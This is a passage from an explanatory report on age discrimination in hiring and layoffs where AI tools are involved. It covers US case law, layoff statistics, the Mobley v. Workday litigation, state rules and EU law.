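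A good audit of age would also need to separate age from experience. It could give a model three versions of a CV: one from a 35-year-old with ten years in the occupation, one from a 58-year-old career changer with the same ten years, and one from a 58-year-old with thirty. Comparing the model's responses to the first two would measure the effect of age, and comparing its responses to the last two would measure the effect of experience. Comparing only the first and third, as an audit with realistic CVs might do, would combine the two effects.

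### How software can infer age

Leaving out the date of birth does little to hide a person's age. *Beyond the Name* used 620 CVs to test whether nine language models could still recognise applicants' social and cultural background after the researchers had controlled for details that are easy to remove. The models did so perfectly when the remaining clues were prominent. The study didn't test age, but a long career leaves many clues to it. Someone who graduated in 1989 is probably in their late fifties. If the applicant deletes that year, a first job in 1990 gives nearly the same information, and so does a skills list that includes software last sold twenty years ago.

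Employers can also exclude older people through rules that don't mention age. Suppose a company tells its software to reject anyone with more than 15 years' experience as overqualified. That rule might reject 80 out of 100 applicants in their fifties, but only 5 out of 100 in their thirties. Requiring applicants to have graduated recently would have a similar effect.

Software trained on a company's past decisions could adopt its interviewers' preferences. The employers in Neumark's comparison chose whom to interview without seeing applicants' ages but later turned the older ones down. If an employer like these trained a model to predict which applicants would get a job offer, the model would learn that people with long careers rarely got one. It might then stop recommending them for interview, even though the people who used to choose interviewees had treated them fairly. Removing ages from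 the training data wouldn't prevent this if the data still included the lengths of applicants' careers.

Applicants can use AI to hide their age. A chatbot can rewrite a CV to omit the graduation date, cover only the last ten years and modernise old job titles. This may get an older person past a biased recruiter or an experience limit, but it also makes someone with thirty years of experience look like someone with ten. Neumark's findings suggest that the interviewer may reject the applicant anyway. As Stephany and colleagues point out, employers also learn less from a polished application when it is easier to produce. Employers who stop trusting CVs may rely more on interviews, where age is hard to hide.

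### Wanting experience and rejecting older applicants

An employer can value experience and still not want an older applicant, because the value of experience may level off early. In the 2023 survey, carried out with the OECD, 79% of employers said they would interview someone with five years' experience, and 85% said they would interview someone with twenty-five. Even a mild preference for younger people could cancel out that six-point difference.

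At least in some occupations, employers pay their older employees more than their younger ones. Zakrzewska reports that managers aged 55 to 65 earn over 50% more than managers aged 25 to 34, while the difference in the least skilled occupations is only 5%. Part of the difference may be pay for company-specific knowledge. High pay can count against senior applicants elsewhere, because a new employer may assume they will expect a similar salary or leave as soon as they find a better job.

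New recruits made up 15% of employees aged 35 to 44 across the OECD in 2022, but only 9.5% of those aged 55 to 64. Aitken notes that this may be partly because older people are less inclined to change jobs. Hiring rates for older workers have generally not improved in 25 years, although their employment rates have risen considerably. Older workers have been keeping their jobs for longer, but those who lose one have not found it easier to get another.

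Suppose a manager scores applicants by giving four points for each year of experience, up to ten years, and up to 60 points for everything else. The manager also takes ten points off anyone over 55, assuming they will struggle with new tools. Three applicants each earn 50 points for everything else. A 25-year-old with one year of experience scores 54, a 35-year-old with ten years scores 90, and a 58-year-old with thirty years scores 80.

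Now suppose AI makes experience twice as valuable to the company, so the manager gives eight points for each year. The beginner scores 58, the 35-year-old 130 and the 58-year-old 120. The 58-year-old's lead over the beginner has grown from 26 points to 62, but the 35-year-old still gets the job. The 58-year-old would win only if the manager gave credit for experience beyond ten years, and that credit would have to outweigh the deduction unless the manager dropped it. Credit for those extra years is most likely in work where rare events matter, such as maintaining an old banking system that last failed badly in 2003.

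## Age discrimination law and the court record

The manager who took ten points off every applicant over 55 may have broken American law. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 forbids employers to reject, dismiss or underpay people aged 40 or over because of their age. It covers employers with at least 20 employees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA)*. A federal agency, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), enforces it. The Act prohibits discrimination based on age but not on experience, so an employer accused of age bias often argues that it acted on something else, such as a high salary or out-of-date skills.

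In 2004 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act allows employers to favour older workers over younger ones, so the "reverse age discrimination" that Sean Murphy described in Silicon Valley would be legal under it.

### Proving that age decided the outcome

In *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that a worker who alleges intentional age discrimination must prove that the employer would have decided differently if not for age. Suppose a manager is choosing between a 35-year-old who scores 90 and a 58-year-old whose score the manager lowers by 10 points because of age. If the 58-year-old's score drops from 95 to 85, age decided the outcome and the older applicant should win in court. If it drops from 85 to 75, the older applicant would have lost the job anyway, so the claim fails even though the manager was biased. If the bias had been about race or sex, a court could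 still rule that the employer broke the law, though it would award no damages.

Few managers write down such a deduction, so workers usually have to infer it from remarks, from explanations that keep changing, or from the age of whoever got the job.

### Rules that don't mention age

A rule that looks neutral can also be illegal if it disproportionately harms a protected group. This is called disparate impact, and the worker doesn't have to prove intent. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court accepted such claims under the age law but made them hard to win. Jackson, Mississippi, had given proportionately larger raises to police officers with less than five years' service, who tended to be younger. The older officers lost because the city wanted to match what nearby police forces paid, which the court considered a reasonable factor other than age. In a race or sex case, the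 employer would have to meet the stricter standard of business necessity.

The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that an employer must prove that the factor it relied on was reasonable. The case was about layoffs at a nuclear laboratory, where managers had scored staff on performance, critical skills and flexibility, which included whether they could retrain for other work. Of the 31 people who lost their jobs, 30 were aged 40 or older. The Court left it to the lower courts to decide whether the laboratory's scoring was reasonable. A company that scores its staff on readiness for AI could face a similar claim.

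Courts disagree about whether job applicants can sue over disparate impact. Dale Kleber, a 58-year-old lawyer, applied for a job that required at least three and no more than seven years' experience. The company hired a 29-year-old. In 2019 a federal appeals court in Chicago ruled against Kleber because the relevant clause of the Act refers to harm to someone's "status as an employee", which an outside applicant doesn't have. The clause also protects "any individual" from losing employment opportunities, which supports the opposite reading. Under the court's reading, Kleber could challenge the limit only by proving that the company had used it to keep older people out, though the company's own staff could challenge a similar limit on promotions without that proof.

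### Selecting staff by AI proficiency or pay

*Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993) is the main precedent on whether an employer can act on something that tends to rise or fall with age. The company had dismissed a 62-year-old a few weeks before he would have earned a pension by completing ten years' service. The Supreme Court held that years of service and age differ, since a younger employee may have worked for the company longer than an older one. Dismissing a worker to avoid paying a pension breaks another law but isn't age discrimination in itself, though it could be if the employer used length of service as a stand-in for age.

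By the same reasoning, a company can give all its staff a practical test of AI skills and dismiss those who do worst, even if most of those dismissed are over 50. It would discriminate if it assumed that a 58-year-old couldn't use AI, or if it kept older staff off the training course because of their age. Older staff could still challenge the test over its disparate impact, but the company would have a good defence if their jobs required those skills. Scoring people on how often they use AI would be harder to defend, because someone who gets a good answer at the first attempt would score lower than someone who needs five.

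Daily Journal's *The New Frontier of Age Discrimination* warns that "AI fluency" can become a coded way of asking for younger people. It describes a company that eliminates an older employee's job, automates part of the work and hires someone younger to do the rest. Asking for AI fluency is weak evidence of age discrimination on its own, since many jobs require it. The older employee would have a stronger case if the company had never tested anyone's skills, or had hired a younger person who knew no more about AI.

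Cutting the highest-paid staff is usually legal too, because pay, like length of service, is not the same as age. Such cuts will probably affect older workers more, but saving money is likely to count as a reasonable factor other than age. The law therefore gives weak protection to long-serving staff whose pay reflects knowledge that AI has made obsolete.

### What layoff statistics show

Suppose a company has 100 employees aged 40 or over and 100 under 40, and dismisses 30 of the older group and 15 of the younger. If age made no difference, each group would average 22.5 of the 45 dismissals, so the older group had 7.5 more than expected. Chance typically moves the number by about three (the standard deviation is 2.96), so the gap is about 2.5 standard deviations. A gap at least this large would occur by chance once or twice in a hundred layoffs. Courts often treat a gap of two or three standard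 deviations as evidence that something other than chance caused it.

Under the four-fifths rule, a selection procedure is suspect if one group's success rate is less than 80% of another's. The company kept 70% of its older staff and 85% of its younger staff. It passes because 70/85 is 0.82, even though older staff were twice as likely to lose their jobs (30% against 15%).

| Layoff | Dismissed, 40 and over | Dismissed, under 40 | Gap in standard deviations | Retention ratio |
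|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 30 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 2.5 | 0.82 |
| A fifth of the size | 6 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 1.1 | 0.82 |
| Ten times the size | 300 of 1,000 | 150 of 1,000 | 8.0 | 0.82 |
| Only older staff dismissed | 10 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 3.2 | 0.90 |

The number of standard deviations shows how unlikely the gap would be by chance, but it depends heavily on how many people are involved. The retention ratio measures the size of the gap, but it is a poor guide to layoffs because most people keep their jobs, so a company can pass the four-fifths rule even if everyone it dismisses is over 40. That rule comes from federal guidelines on race, sex and ethnicity, which don't apply to age, so it is only a rule of thumb in age cases.

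Neither figure shows why the gap arose. Suppose AI had taken over much of the administrators' work, and the company in the example dismissed 60% of them and 10% of everyone else. If 40 of the older staff and 10 of the younger ones were administrators, it would dismiss 24 + 6 = 30 older people and 6 + 9 = 15 younger ones. Within each department, older and younger staff would have had the same risk of dismissal. The older administrators could still challenge the decision to cut their department, but the company would probably argue that automation was a reasonable factor other than age. The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that data can also serve as evidence of intentional discrimination.

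Dismissed workers often get the figures for this calculation from their employer. Companies commonly offer severance pay in return for a promise not to sue. Under a 1990 amendment, such a waiver of age claims is valid only if it is "knowing and voluntary" (Federal Register, 1998). In a group layoff, the employer must disclose the job titles and ages of everyone selected and the ages of comparable staff it kept (text reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Waiver of rights or claims*). The list covers the "decisional unit", the part of the organisation from which the employer chose whom to dismiss (FindLaw, *EEOC Issues Final Regulations Governing Waivers Of Rights And Claims Under ADEA*). Workers then have 45 days to consider the offer and seven days after signing to change their minds.

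An employer that doesn't ask for waivers doesn't have to provide the list. The list also doesn't have to include pay, length of service or AI test scores, so it can reveal an age gap but can't show whether the employer was selecting workers by some other criterion.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and received no offers, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025). In 2023 he sued Workday in federal court in California, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

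Workday replied that it wasn't the employer and had rejected nobody. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate-impact claims to continue. Workday could be acting as the employers' agent if they had let its software decide whom to reject or recommend, whereas a company that only sold spreadsheets to recruiters would not be. Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* explains that an employer's agent can itself count as an employer under these laws.

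By 2025 four other people over 40 had joined Mobley's age claim. On 16 May that year Lin gave it preliminary approval as a nationwide collective action, which people have to opt in to. According to BriefGlance's *AI on Trial*, it was open to people aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and been turned down, and the deadline to join was 7 March 2026. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that lawyers thought millions might be eligible. More than 15,000 people joined.

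Workday then used the argument that had defeated Kleber, that the age law doesn't let applicants sue over disparate impact. Lin rejected it on 6 March 2026. HR Dive (2026) reports that she was persuaded by the EEOC's long-standing view that the law covers applicants. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing, an employment lawyer, sums up the order's effect as "not much, carry on". Lin had decided only that the plaintiffs would have a valid claim if their allegations were true. But her order matters for applicants in California, because a ruling for Workday would have ended their federal disparate-impact claims over age.

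In June 2026 Lin also let claims under California law continue, and on 6 July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal the March ruling, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. An appeals court could still overturn that ruling later.

On 10 November Workday asked Lin to break up the collective, which would mean its members had to sue individually. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments. Members must have been "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" by its AI features, and Workday says there is no evidence this happened to most of them. Each employer decides whether to switch the features on. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over doesn't include it.

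The missing age data is a serious problem for the plaintiffs, because a disparate-impact claim needs a comparison between older and younger applicants. Workday also argues that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that used the features as from nearly 500 that didn't. This argument is weaker, because the collective consists of people who were turned down, so their accounts can't show whether the software made rejection more likely. A more informative test would compare how often each employer rejected older and younger applicants before and after it switched the features on.

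Lin will hear the motion on 9 March 2027, along with the plaintiffs' request to bring class actions over race, sex, age and disability. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software disadvantages older applicants. Workday denies the claims and says its AI is not trained to use or identify age.

### Layoffs, age and AI in court

The best-known layoff suits of 2025 and 2026 concern either age or AI and seldom clearly link the two, but an earlier case does. In 2023, two human-resources employees, aged 62 and 66, alleged that IBM had dismissed them to make room for younger workers as it relied more on AI for their kind of work, according to Bloomberg Law's *Older IBM Workers Cite AI Tool Reliance in Age Bias Lawsuit* (2023). The allegation that IBM wanted younger people for the remaining work strengthens their age claim, which would be weak if AI had simply taken over their tasks.

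Nicolas Franchet lost his job at Meta in February 2025, aged 54, after about 13 years there. According to ArcaMax, his suit uses data that Meta gave to dismissed staff to allege that employees aged 50 and over were 2.5 times as likely to lose their jobs as those under 40, while all employees aged 40 and over were 1.5 times as likely. Grouping everyone aged 40 and over together can therefore hide a larger gap among the oldest staff. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether workers can base a disparate-impact claim on a narrower group, such as people over 50. Meta declined to comment on the suit.

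In September 2026 a man who had worked at the technology company Unisys for 46 years alleged that all 13 people dismissed in a layoff were 59 or older (Romero (2026), in *46-year employee says Unisys layoff targeted only older workers*). If the employer chose from a large group without regard to age, this would happen about once in 8,000 layoffs if half the group were 59 or older, and about once in four if 90% were. A suit against IBM that month alleges that internal documents called veteran staff "dinobabies" and "old heads" (Romero (2026), in *Stray Slack message allegedly exposed IBM's plan to replace older workers*). Such remarks, if genuine, could help prove intent, which statistics alone seldom prove.

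The main suit over using AI to choose whom to dismiss concerns medical and parental leave, not age. Twenty-six Meta employees alleged in July 2026 that the company had relied on AI systems, activity monitoring and dashboards of AI use to select people for a layoff of about 8,000. Employees on leave couldn't build up the scores they needed, according to *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026). Meta says that people made the decisions. Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta's Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions* reports that the judge refused to halt the layoffs but has not ruled on whether the selection was legal. Older workers could make a similar argument about AI dashboards, since they use AI less on average, but Meta could answer that AI use was a reasonable factor other than age.

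Sanzenbacher found that older people have been leaving AI-exposed jobs more often since ChatGPT's release. That doesn't help an individual plaintiff much, because the plaintiff still has to show what a particular employer did.

### Federal retreat and state rules

The federal government has largely stopped helping workers with disparate-impact claims. In April 2025 Donald Trump signed an executive order aimed at eliminating such liability "to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). That September the EEOC told its staff to close almost all pending complaints based only on unintentional discrimination, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025). Workers then had 90 days after receiving a letter from the agency to sue on their own. If a complaint also alleged intentional bias, the agency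 would investigate only that part, according to the law firm Littler.

In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, declared the disparate-impact rules on race and sex unconstitutional as the EEOC interprets them. Its opinion concerns Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, not the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA). The EEOC also plans to withdraw the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency's plans don't change the statute, and private plaintiffs can still sue under it. Age claims likewise rest on the ADEA and *Smith*, which the agency can't undo. But a worker who sues without the agency has to pay for lawyers and statisticians, or find a lawyer willing to take the risk, and many will give up.

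Some states have moved in the opposite direction. Since October 2025, California's regulations have made clear that using an automated hiring system can break state discrimination law through its effects, and they require employers to keep the system's records for four years. Illinois has forbidden employers since January 2026 to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, and requires them to tell workers when they use AI in employment decisions. Both states protect people aged 40 and over. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

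New York City requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools, with fines of up to $1,500 a day for each violation. The audits cover race, ethnicity and sex but not age, so a tool could pass even if it rejected every applicant over 50.

### The European Union

EU law protects people of every age. Directive 2000/78 requires member states to ban both direct age discrimination and neutral rules that put an age group at a particular disadvantage. It also covers job applicants. Favouring older workers, which American federal law permits, therefore needs a justification in the EU. In 2010 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a German rule that ignored work done before the age of 25 when calculating notice periods, because it treated younger workers unfairly.

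However, the directive lets countries treat people differently by age if they have a legitimate aim, such as bringing young people into work, and use appropriate and necessary means. Differences that can be justified include minimum experience requirements and a maximum recruitment age for jobs that need long training. EU countries can also allow compulsory retirement at pension age under certain conditions, while American law forbids it for most jobs. In Germany, an employer choosing whom to dismiss for business reasons generally has to consider age and length of service, which tends to protect older staff. But the employer can make the selection within age groups so that the remaining workforce isn't too old.

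European applicants have trouble getting evidence too. Galina Meister, a software developer in her mid-forties, applied to a German company that wanted an experienced developer. It rejected her without an interview, advertised the job again and rejected her a second time. In 2012 the Court of Justice ruled that the company didn't have to tell her whether it had hired someone else, or why. But a national court could consider a refusal to disclose any information when deciding whether there were signs of discrimination.

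The EU's AI Act should make more evidence available. It classes software that filters job applications, evaluates candidates or helps decide on promotions and dismissals as high-risk. Developers will have to check their training data for bias that could lead to illegal discrimination, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Employers will have to keep its logs and tell applicants and workers that they are using it. People seriously affected by its output will be able to ask the employer to explain the system's role in the decision. These duties were to start in August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027. European employers are already liable under national discrimination law if their software unlawfully disadvantages older applicants.
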